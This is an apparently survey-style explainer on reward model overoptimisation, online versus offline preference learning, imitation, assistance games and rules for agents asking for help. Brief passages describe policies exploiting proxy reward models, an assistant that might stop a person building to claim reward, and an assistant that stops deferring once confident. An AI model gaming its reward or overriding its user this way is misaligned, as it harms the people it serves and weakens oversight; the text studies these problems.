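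Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. They used a six-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised a language model against a smaller model, using either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n*, which generates $n$ replies and keeps the one with the highest score.

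They measured how far the policy had moved by its *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the starting policy. This is the average, over the new policy's replies, of the logarithm of how much more probable each reply has become. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the true reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Both curves rise and then fall. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, best-of-n would reach its highest true reward, 1.25, at $d=2.5$, and would be back at zero by $d=5$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then confirmed its prediction up to $n=60{,}000$.

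Two kinds of error contribute to these curves. The first is random noise in the reward model's scores. Some replies score high partly because of this noise, so progress is slower than the scores suggest, but the noise does not necessarily reverse it. The fall comes mainly from the second kind, errors on replies that are unlike the training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

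Retraining on fresh comparisons addresses the second kind of error. Suppose the policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round earns $(d/k)(\alpha-\beta\log(d/k))$, and the total is

$$d(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

Fresh feedback therefore adds $\beta d\log k$. If the formula held exactly, the best achievable reward would be proportional to the number of rounds, but reward cannot keep growing that way for long. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail once the rounds became short enough.

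Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds directly, again using a larger reward model in place of people. In the first round, the true score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences, as long as training restarted from the original policy each round. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

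Pooling the comparisons from every round worked better than keeping only the latest batch. Restarting the policy each round mattered because a policy that had already over-optimised was hard to repair. When each round continued from the previous policy, the average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, despite the new feedback.

Collecting more comparisons in advance also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement Δ that $M$ comparisons can support when the KL divergence is at most $K$:

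$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

σ is the spread of true rewards among replies, and $p$ is the share of all possible replies that suit a given prompt. If $p$ is 1 and $K$ is large, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%. The theory treats the rewards of different replies as independent, so a comparison gives no information about replies it does not include, whereas real reward models generalise to such replies to some extent.

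Even so, the predicted growth fits experiments over the same range of comparisons well. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, against 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. $\log M$ fit almost equally well, at 99.0%. The theorem also requires the designers to choose pairs without knowing anything about their rewards. When a training loop compares the policy's latest replies, people's earlier answers affect which pairs they see next, so the limit does not apply.

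### Fresh replies and fixed judges

Research on language models often uses "online" for a cheaper arrangement, in which the model's replies are new but an unchanging reward model judges them. Much of this work uses *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which adjusts the policy without fitting a separate reward model. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$, DPO minimises

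$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}\right),$$

where σ is now the function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. This is the Bradley–Terry loss, with the change in a reply's log-probability taking the place of its return. Leaving out the reward model does not prevent over-optimisation: *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fits DPO and related methods too.

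In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often the model generated new replies for DPO. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model separately on open-ended requests, which a reward model judged, and on mathematics problems, which a program checked.

| Replies used for DPO | Open-ended requests: AlpacaEval win rate | Mathematics: Math500 accuracy |
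|---|---|---|
| No further training | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| All generated before training | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| From a copy of the model refreshed every 10 updates | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| From the current model at every update | 83.1% | 58.7% |

Fully online training beat offline training by 30 points on open-ended requests but by only five in mathematics. The difference between the two tasks is smaller in relative terms, since offline training achieved 46% of the online gain on open-ended requests and 56% in mathematics. Refreshing every ten updates worked nearly as well as refreshing at every update. That is encouraging for human feedback, because people can judge occasional batches much more easily than they can keep up with every update.

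Some of the online advantage may come from the preference model used as a judge. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, compared ordinary DPO with an iterative version that fits a separate preference model to the same recorded comparisons, then uses it to label new replies over three rounds. Their offline method, DP3O, also fits a preference model but applies it only to the recorded replies. It gives the policy the probability that each reply is better, as well as the recorded winner. They also repeated the test with some labels reversed.

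| Average win rate | No added label noise | 30% of labels reversed | 45% of labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary offline DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O, also offline | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With no added noise, DP3O closed half the gap without generating any new replies, and it trained in 1.55 hours, compared with 2.67 for iterative DPO. With 45% of labels reversed, iterative DPO got worse in every round. It trains on the replies that its preference model ranks best and worst, and makes no allowance for errors in that ranking. A bad preference model therefore produces bad training pairs, and the policy trained on them generates the next batch of replies.

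Offline training can also do better when the judge is biased rather than noisy. In *CroCo* (2026), which trains models across languages, offline DPO reached about 0.6 above the baseline and stayed there, while online DPO with the same external reward model stayed within 0.2 of the baseline. According to the paper, this is because online training keeps steering the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) found that online training did much worse with a small, weak judge than with a dedicated reward model.

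In theory, learning from fresh replies is more efficient than learning from a fixed set, provided the labels are accurate. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* finds that the amount of data needed to make up for poor coverage grows in proportion to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ with fresh replies and to $1/\varepsilon^2$ with a fixed set, where ε is the target error. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore doubles this amount with fresh replies and multiplies it by 100 with a fixed set. The result requires sufficiently large batches, a policy class of a simple form that contains the target policy, and labels that follow people's true preferences according to the Bradley–Terry model. If a fixed reward model supplies the labels, the last condition holds only as far as its judgements remain accurate on the new replies.

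Some methods update the reward model on new behaviour without asking people for more comparisons. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the reward model labels the policy's latest replies as better or worse and is then trained on those labels. *PrefO2O* transfers preference labels from related robot tasks to the new trajectories. These methods keep the reward model up to date with the policy's behaviour, but a mistake about what people want can carry over into the new labels.

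### The same problem in imitation

Compounding errors also affect agents that learn by copying an expert. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the learner chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. One mistake may take the learner somewhere the expert never went. With no examples to follow there, it may go wrong at every remaining step. There are $T$ chances to make the first mistake, and each can cost up to $T$. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the expected total cost $J$ satisfies

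$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon,$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the learner's policy and $\pi^*$ the expert's.

A year later, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner acts, sometimes with the expert taking over in the early rounds, and the expert labels the states that come up with the action it would have taken. The algorithm adds these labels to all the earlier ones, trains a new policy and repeats. The learner therefore gets examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. After roughly $uT$ rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

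$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon_N+O(1).$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best available policy, averaged over the states from all $N$ rounds, $u$ is an upper bound on how much one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards, and $O(1)$ is a term that does not grow with $T$. For 100 steps, an error of 0.001 and a $u$ of 2, the main term is 0.2, compared with 10 for plain copying.

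This form of the bound assumes unlimited samples in each round and a learning algorithm whose average regret over the rounds shrinks to zero. The improvement also depends on the agent being able to recover from mistakes. If a single wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again. DAgger also needs an expert who can name the right action, whereas a person can often compare two backflips without knowing how to control the robot's joints.

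### What remains when training ends

DAgger and fresh comparisons both provide feedback on states that the policy reaches in its training environment. Developers usually freeze the policy after training. If the policy then encounters a new kind of situation in deployment, there is no longer a training loop to collect labels on it.

A correct reward function would not solve this problem, because reward affects a policy only through the situations in which training applies it. Many reinforcement learning algorithms adjust the policy's parameters θ along an estimate of the gradient

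$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi,\;a\sim\pi}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\,A(s,a)\big],$$

leaving out a constant factor. Here $d_\pi$ is the distribution of states that the policy reaches in training, and $A(s,a)$ measures how much better action $a$ is than the policy's average choice in state $s$. A state that never occurs in training has no weight in this average, however sensible the reward function would be there. The policy still does something in that state, but what it does depends on parameters that other states have shaped.

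In the CoinRun training levels, running right earns the full reward, so the gradient does not favour looking for the coin. Trinh and colleagues found signs that their agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. They suggest that the training algorithm, PPO, fails to capture features that are not immediately relevant to reward. If so, the deployed agent lacks the information it would need to change its behaviour.

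The trained policy also does not normally use the reward function to choose its actions. Developers could keep a reward model running in deployment, as best-of-n does, but it can only choose among the actions the policy proposes. If every proposal is to keep running right, even a perfect reward model cannot select a route to the coin. The agent could instead continue training on the reward model's scores, with no further human labels, but it would have to learn by trial and error and would probably miss some coins before it learned to look for them. That may be acceptable in a video game, but trial and error is a poor way to learn about irreversible mistakes.

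## Making a request for help one of the agent's actions

When a trained policy encounters a situation its training did not cover, a person present may know what to do. To benefit, the agent needs a way to ask for help and use the reply. The simplest design adds asking for help to the agent's available actions, alongside moving left or jumping.

### The ask action

The designers add the action *ask* to the set of task actions $\mathcal{A}$, so the agent chooses from $\mathcal{A}\cup\{\text{ask}\}$. Choosing *ask* gives a reward of $-c$, where $c$ is the penalty for asking, and adds the mentor's answer $y$ to the agent's observations. In the simplest version, the task pauses until the mentor answers. The agent's next action can depend on both $y$ and $h$, where $h$ is everything the agent observed before asking. The policy therefore needs a memory or an input reserved for answers.

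The cost $c$ of a question is in the same units as the task's reward. If $c$ is 0.5, the designers would give up half a point of reward to spare the mentor one question. The right value of $c$ varies between people and occasions, so *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains a single model that takes the cost as part of its prompt and adjusts how readily it asks.

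The agent should ask when the answer is worth more than it costs. The *value of information* is the gain in expected reward from having the answer before choosing an action:

$$\text{VoI}=\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\mathbb{E}[r(a)\mid h,y]\Big]-\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\mathbb{E}[r(a)\mid h].$$

The agent calculates the first term by finding the best action for each possible answer and averaging the expected rewards over the answers it might receive. The second term is the highest reward it can expect without asking. In a task with many steps, $r(a)$ becomes the total reward from that point on. By the agent's own estimate, the value of information is never negative, since it could always ignore the answer. The value is zero if no possible answer would lead the agent to a better action than the one it already favours.

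### A worked example

Suppose an assistant has to serve one of two goals, and assigns probability 0.7 to goal A and 0.3 to goal B. Serving the right goal earns 10, serving the wrong one earns −20, and doing nothing earns 0. Without asking, the assistant's best choice is to act on A, which has an expected value of $0.7\times10-0.3\times20=1$. If it could ask which goal is right and get a perfectly reliable answer, it would always earn 10. The answer is therefore worth $10-1=9$, and the assistant should ask if $c$ is below 9.

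If the mentor is right only 90% of the time, following the answer earns $0.9\times10-0.1\times20=7$ on average, and the question is worth 6. At 75% accuracy, the assistant should no longer follow every answer. If the mentor says A, the probability of A rises to 0.875 and the assistant should act on it. If the mentor says B, the probability of B rises only to about 0.56. That is too low to risk losing 20, so the assistant should do nothing. The question is still worth 2.75, because the assistant avoids acting on A when the mentor says B.

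The value also depends on what is at stake. If the penalty for serving the wrong goal were 1 instead of 20, acting at once would be worth 6.7 and a perfect answer would add only 3.3, although the assistant would be as uncertain as before. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) criticises methods that choose questions by how much they reduce uncertainty, because such methods ignore the stakes.

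They also consider people who can correct the assistant after it acts, which makes asking in advance less valuable. Suppose a person could reverse a wrong choice in the original example, so that the assistant ended up with 9 instead of −20. Acting first would then be worth $0.7\times10+0.3\times9=9.7$, and asking first would be worthwhile only if $c$ were below 0.3.

All these calculations use the assistant's own probabilities. Suppose it believes that A has probability 0.99, when the true probability is still 0.7. It expects to earn 9.7 by acting on A, so it values a perfect answer at only 0.3. If $c$ is 0.5, it doesn't ask, and it earns 1 on average when asking would have earned it 9.5. The rule for asking worked as intended but relied on a bad estimate, so its usefulness depends heavily on how well the agent detects its own uncertainty.

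### What the mentor can answer

When a CoinRun agent encounters a misplaced coin, a mentor could help by judging a move the agent proposes, naming the right move, saying where the coin is, or taking over the controls to fetch the coin.

A judgement is often the easiest answer to give, since it takes the same skill as comparing two clips. But it may not help much, because if the agent has seven possible moves and the mentor rejects one, six remain. Naming the right move tells the agent exactly what to do, and the agent can follow the advice without understanding it. Trinh and colleagues' agent, whose internal state apparently did not represent the coin, could still jump left when told to. However, the advice covers only one step, so the agent has to ask again unless it can apply the answer to similar states, as Plaut and colleagues' agent does.

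Letting the mentor take control for a period, as in Danesh and colleagues' design, avoids repeated questions when several moves in a row matter. However, it takes more of the mentor's time, and the mentor must be able to perform the task. A short answer that gives a fact or a subgoal can guide many steps, but only if the agent can interpret it. For example, a policy that has no representation of coins can't use the answer "The coin is behind you."

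*A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information* (Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé III, 2021) describes an early system built around these richer answers. The agent moves through simulated houses in search of an object, such as a rice cooker in a kitchen. At each step, it can ask for a description of where it is, a better description of the goal, or a subgoal, or it can move or declare the current goal finished. Each type of request carries a fixed penalty, and the agent is also penalized for ending the task in the wrong place.

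When the agent receives a description of its current location, it adds the description to its history of observations. A new description of the goal replaces the old one. If the answer is a subgoal, the agent puts it on top of a stack, pursues it until declaring it finished, and then returns to the goal underneath. The simulated assistant picks a subgoal about halfway along the shortest route, up to a maximum distance. If the goal is 16 steps away, the first subgoal might be eight steps away, and another request could halve that distance.

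One policy has already learned to navigate from descriptions, and a second learns by reinforcement learning when to make each request. The second policy receives the first one's internal features and action probabilities as input, so it can learn which information would improve the first one's behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues preferred reinforcement learning to imitating human questions because a robot with poor vision might need to ask what objects are next to it, which people rarely need to do.

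In houses the agent had not seen before, asking for help raised its success rate by up to seven times. It did better than an agent with perfect perception and perfect descriptions of the goal, because that agent could not ask for subgoals. However, the assistant in these tests was a program that was always available and knew the agent's location, the goal and the best route. The results show how useful good answers can be, but they don't measure how often real people would provide them.

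Later work also lets the agent choose which type of feedback to request. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* describes a robot that learns which behaviour is unsafe. It first selects critical states to ask about, then picks the type of feedback it estimates will be most informative in each.

### One policy that learns and acts

The worked example involved a single decision, but in a longer task the agent can also choose when to ask. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) argues that this favours agents that use a single policy both to learn what people want and to act on it. Rohin Shah, the paper's lead author and a researcher at DeepMind, explained the argument on the podcast TalkRL.

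Shah contrasts two designs, *reward learning* and *assistance*. In reward learning, one module estimates what the person wants, possibly by asking questions, and a second module acts on that estimate. The estimate can include uncertainty, so the second module can still be cautious, but it can't ask further questions. In assistance, a single policy both learns what the person wants and acts on it. The policy treats the true reward function as an unknown fact about the world and gathers information about it when that would help with the task.

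In Shah's main example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be contacted. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. An assistive robot can make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask her which filling she wants, and finish the pie.

Suppose the crust takes an hour, the rest of the pie takes another hour, and Alice gets home in an hour. The assistive robot has the right pie ready in two hours. A robot that must finish learning before it acts has to wait for Alice, so its pie takes three hours. If it starts immediately, it has to guess the filling, and with three equally likely fillings it will be wrong two times in three.

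A single policy can also ask only the questions that matter for its plans. Shah imagines a household robot that sensibly asks when its owner likes to eat dinner, then asks what colour they would paint the house and where they would hide if Martians landed. A module that only learns preferences has no reason to skip any of these questions, because they all concern the owner's preferences. A robot that also plans its actions can predict that Martians are unlikely to arrive and postpone that question until there is some sign of them.

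The third benefit is that an assistive robot can learn from a person's actions and help with the same task, without asking questions. If Alice starts to collect ingredients for a pie, the robot can infer what she is doing and fetch the mixing bowl. A reward-learning robot could watch her make this pie and then help with the next one.

Shah and colleagues also prove that reward learning is equivalent to a restricted form of assistance in which all the communication happens before any of the acting, so the advantage of assistance comes from removing this restriction. Shah thinks that alternating between a learning module and an acting module, with ten steps of each, doesn't give the same advantage. The modules still don't share information about their plans, so the acting module can't plan around a future answer and the learning module has no information about which answers will matter.

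These are claims about ideal agents. Shah says the paper is about whether the best policy under this model is one people would want, and doesn't cover how to find it. He also distinguishes how designers train a system from what it does once trained. In principle, designers could use comparisons and other human feedback to train an agent to behave in the assistive way.

### Assistance games

The formal model behind this argument is the assistance game. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who helped develop it, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that its two players differ mainly in what they know.

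In the version that Laidlaw and colleagues use, a parameter θ specifies the goal. At each step, the person takes an action $a^H_t$ and the assistant an action $a^R_t$, and both receive the same reward, $r_\theta$. The aim is to maximise the expected total

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_H,\pi_R}\big[\,r_\theta(s_0,a^H_0,a^R_0)+\gamma\,r_\theta(s_1,a^H_1,a^R_1)+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}\,r_\theta(s_{T-1},a^H_{T-1},a^R_{T-1})\,\big].$$

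The person's policy $\pi_H$ can depend on θ, but the assistant's policy $\pi_R$ can depend only on the states and actions so far. In the worked example, θ would be either A or B. The designers can give the assistant an ask action, but the person's ordinary actions also carry information about θ.

If the designers assume a fixed rule for how the person behaves, the game becomes a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard model of a task in which the agent cannot see the whole state, here because θ is hidden. Solving a POMDP exactly means tracking the probability of every possible goal and planning for every way those probabilities might change, which quickly becomes impractical. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes this obstacle in a related project, where simulating a human was fairly easy but finding the best robot policy was hard.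 Earlier experiments on assistance games mostly had about ten possible goals or fewer.

Laidlaw and colleagues went much further with AssistanceZero. They used a version of the building game Minecraft in which a person has the plan of a house and the assistant does not. The site measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Placing or removing a block correctly earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1.

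PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm behind the CoinRun agent, did badly. Most of the assistant's early guesses about where to put blocks were wrong and lost reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

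AssistanceZero separates prediction from action during training. One part of its neural network predicts which type of block belongs in each position, and another predicts what the person will do next. A search uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of actions, and the policy learns to choose the actions the search favours. The table shows results with a simulated person on houses not in the training set.

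| Assistant | Share of house completed | Human building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The simulated person matters as much as the algorithm. A model that maximised reward built 99% of a house in ten minutes, while real people built 80%. A model that only imitated recorded human actions built about 40%, because its small errors accumulated. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a model that combined imitation with planning, which built 75%. They based it on only 18 recorded sessions with five people.

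They then tested the assistant with real people, who built the same house alone and with different assistants. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating the expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and a person removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

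This is good evidence that an assistant can learn to act well while it is unsure of the goal. It is less direct evidence for ask actions, because the assistant could not ask questions, such as how high the walls should be. It could only move, place blocks, break blocks or wait, and it learned about the goal by watching. The comparison also did not include an assistant trained fully on human comparisons. Laidlaw and colleagues thought people would find it hard to judge single actions in this game, since more than half of them are movement.

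### Reading what people do

An assistant that learns from a person's ordinary actions can misread them, and the person may then be unable to correct it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) analyses a small example in which a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. A wide design needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall design needs one at the side and one on top. The robot initially gives the wide design a probability of 0.2.

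Suppose the person wants the wide design and puts a block at the side. The robot interprets this literally, as the action of someone building alone. Such a person would always put the block there for the wide design, and half the time for the tall one. The probability of the wide design therefore rises to

$$\frac{0.2\times1}{0.2\times1+0.8\times0.5}=\frac13.$$

The robot still assigns a higher probability to the tall design, so it puts its own block on top and spoils the structure. The person could not have prevented this by starting on top, since that would also have been wrong. Whenever the initial probability of the wide design is below one third, no available action gets it built, even if the robot assumes that the person never makes a mistake.

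Giving the robot an action that asks for help would solve the problem. If a correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, the robot's expected score for putting its block on top is $2/3-1/3=1/3$. A reliable answer would raise this to 1, so the robot should ask if the penalty for asking is less than two thirds of a point.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a different solution, in which the robot assumes that the person anticipates how it will respond. Someone who wanted the tall design would have put the first block on top, because even a literal robot would have understood that, so a block at the side signals the wide design. They prove that this reasoning leads to the best possible joint play whenever every goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by sending it. The proof assumes that people reason about the robot almost perfectly. Earlier critics worried that such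 a robot would misread people who are not trying to signal anything. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it would still respond more to what people do than a literal robot would.

People and assistants may also have to learn these conventions over many interactions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game that repeats for $T$ rounds. In each round, the person sees the current goal and acts, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both then see their shared reward. Even with ten possible goals and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion pairs of policies, so checking them all to find the best one is impractical.

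Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee for this setting. Over time, the average reward approaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. After $T$ rounds, the shortfall shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the two players start with a shared code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies, the shortfall shrinks as $T^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes only four times as many. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage in general unless RP equals NP, which would mean that randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

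The guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm too, changing strategy rarely while the assistant adapts quickly. This is a sensible division of labour, but people do not normally behave this way. The sequence of goals must also be fixed in advance, so the result does not cover an assistant that influences what people want.

### What a trained network may learn instead

All these arguments are about agents that keep track of what they don't know about the goal. Deep learning doesn't necessarily produce such an agent. Designers use a training procedure to find a neural network that does well on the training tasks, rather than writing the network's reasoning themselves. Many different networks may do equally well on those tasks, and only some of them will represent uncertainty about what people want.

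Suppose, for example, that CoinRun had an ask action and that the agent could get the coin in every training level by running right. No answer could improve on that, so if asking carries any penalty, the best training policy never asks. One network might follow this policy because it checks that the coin is in the usual place, and another because it has only learned to run right. Both earn the same reward in training, but only the first would have a reason to ask when the coin moves.

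*Is CIRL a promising agenda*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (an earlier name for assistance games), raises further doubts: the framework doesn't explain how to get from observations of a person to a correct model of what they want, and an assistant will stop deferring to people once it has learned enough from them. One reply is that permanent deference is unnecessary if the system does good things. That is reasonable when the assistant's beliefs are right, but in the worked example, the assistant that wrongly gave A a probability of 0.99 also stopped asking, and it lost 8.5 points on average as a result.

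One response to the problem with deep learning is to make the training tasks uncertain. AssistanceZero is trained with the goal hidden at the start of every episode, so a policy that ignores what the person does loses reward. The trained network built just as much of the house when Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search procedure, which suggests that the policy itself had learned to act under uncertainty. But the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the experiment doesn't show what the assistant would do with a very different goal. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way, with chat messages as the actions and a hidden description of the user's task as the goal, but they have not tested this.

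Another response is to put the decision rule outside the network. REVOIR, a system built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, uses a language model to list what the user might mean and weigh each possibility. It then simulates the user's answers to several candidate questions and estimates how good the resulting action would be. A fixed rule compares the value of asking, minus a penalty for asking, with the value of acting at once. The system looks only one question ahead, so it may undervalue a question that is useful only when combined with a second.

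On ADAPT, a test in which an assistant plans household tasks to suit a user's preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences without additional training. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did better than a version that always asked. In a question-answering test where users could easily correct a wrong answer, it often determined that asking first had no benefit. Language models played the users in these tests.

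The same experiments support the objection to relying on the network alone. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt their questions well to the situation and asked for fewer clarifications when given more reasoning effort. REVOIR avoids this by making the comparison explicit, but a language model still supplies the possible meanings and their weights. If what the user wants is missing from that list, the calculated value of asking can be close to zero.

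## How an agent decides when to ask

To calculate the value of information, an agent needs a list of possible goals, a probability for each, and an estimate of what is at stake. A policy trained by reinforcement learning usually has none of these. It takes an observation and assigns a probability to each action. Designers who want such a policy to ask for help need a substitute, usually a number that they can calculate at every step and that tends to cross a threshold when help would be worthwhile.

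| Rule | The agent asks when | What the designers need before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Action confidence | The policy spreads its probability over several actions | Training runs, to set a threshold |
| Anomaly detection | The observation looks unlike those from training | Training observations and a second network to score new ones |
| Variance of the return | The total reward could turn out very differently | An extra estimate, learned alongside the policy |
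| Learned asking | Asking has paid off in similar situations | A mentor during training |
| Conformal prediction | More than one action is plausible | Several hundred solved examples of the kind of task the agent will face |

### Confidence and novelty

The policy's own output is the signal that takes the least computation. The network gives each action $a$ a score $z_a$, called a *logit*, and turns the logits into probabilities with $p_a=e^{z_a}/\sum_b e^{z_b}$. The agent can ask when its highest probability is too low, or when the *entropy*, $-\sum_a p_a\log p_a$, is too high. Entropy is zero when one action has all the probability and greatest when all actions are equally likely. With three actions, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39, while 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 have an entropy of 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10. With a threshold of 0.8 on either measure, the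 agent would ask only in the second case.

A threshold on the logits can give a different result from a threshold on the probabilities. Logits of 5, 2 and 2 produce the same probabilities as logits of 1, −2 and −2, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, but the highest logit is much lower in the second case. If unfamiliar observations lower all the logits by the same amount, the probabilities will not change.

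All these rules measure how firmly the policy favours one action, which is only loosely related to whether it needs help. A CoinRun agent on flat ground may be equally likely to run or jump because either will do. PPO training also normally includes a small bonus for randomness, so choices like this can stay random. A policy can also be very confident in a wrong action.

Anomaly detection assesses the situation instead of the action. *Deep SVDD*, the detector in both of the main experiments below, trains a neural network $f$ to map each training observation as close as possible to a fixed centre $c$. The anomaly score for a new observation $x$ is the distance $\lVert f(x)-c\rVert$, and the agent asks for help when the score is too high. The detector needs no mentor or reward and is fast enough to run at every time step. However, it has no information about which novelties matter. A new background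 colour may raise the score more than a displaced coin, although only the coin requires different behaviour. Plaut and colleagues use a related rule based on distance from situations the mentor has already handled, and can prove guarantees for it.

### Variance, and learning to ask

Neither kind of rule considers how much reward is at stake. Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, have the agent ask when its total future reward could vary widely. Many learning algorithms already estimate $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Singi and colleagues add an estimate $M(s,a)$ of the expected *squared* return. The return equals the immediate reward $r$ plus γ times the return from the next state, so squaring it gives

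$$M(s,a)\approx r^2+2\gamma\,r\,Q(s',a')+\gamma^2M(s',a'),\qquad \text{Var}=M(s,a)-Q(s,a)^2,$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. (The paper's printed formula leaves the $r$ out of the middle term.) The agent updates $M$ during training in the same way as $Q$.

If an action leads to a return of 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, $Q$ is 5, $M$ is 50 and the variance is 25. If it always leads to 10, the variance is zero. Singi and colleagues reason that help is less useful when the outcome is certain, which makes sense for an agent that reliably succeeds. But the variance is also zero for an agent that always gets a return of 0, even though it may need a mentor most.

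The rule was tested in three small grid mazes. In two, the agent moved in its chosen direction with probability 0.45 and in a random direction otherwise, while the mentor's moves always worked. In the third, the agent could see only the five-by-five patch around it and could confuse places that looked alike, but the mentor knew where it was. From its estimates, the agent identified four of the five states with the highest variance in two of the mazes, and one of the five in the other.

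For comparison, Singi and colleagues trained agents that treated asking for help as an ordinary action with a penalty. In the slippery mazes, each of these agents made about 70,000 requests during training, while the variance-based agent made none. When both kinds of agent made the same number of requests in deployment, they did about equally well in a maze full of traps. With the limited view, the variance-based agent did better when it could ask more than twice and up to eight times.

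The penalty-based agent did better in a maze with a dangerous shortcut. It had learned to head for the shortcut because it could ask for help there. The variance-based agent had learned its route without help, so it went around the shortcut. Shah's pie-making robot gains the same advantage by planning around a future answer. The drawback is that the penalty affects the agent throughout learning. In the shortcut maze, none of the penalty values the researchers tried produced an agent that finished the task with only two requests.

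*Asking for Help with a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Vandenhof, 2020) also makes asking for help an action the agent can take in any state, with a fixed penalty each time. The algorithm estimates the value of information to choose between asking a teacher, trying something new and doing what has worked so far. On a maze and the Atari game Freeway, it earned more reward than standard reinforcement learning without a teacher. The aim was to speed up learning, so the agent asked about the situations it was training on.

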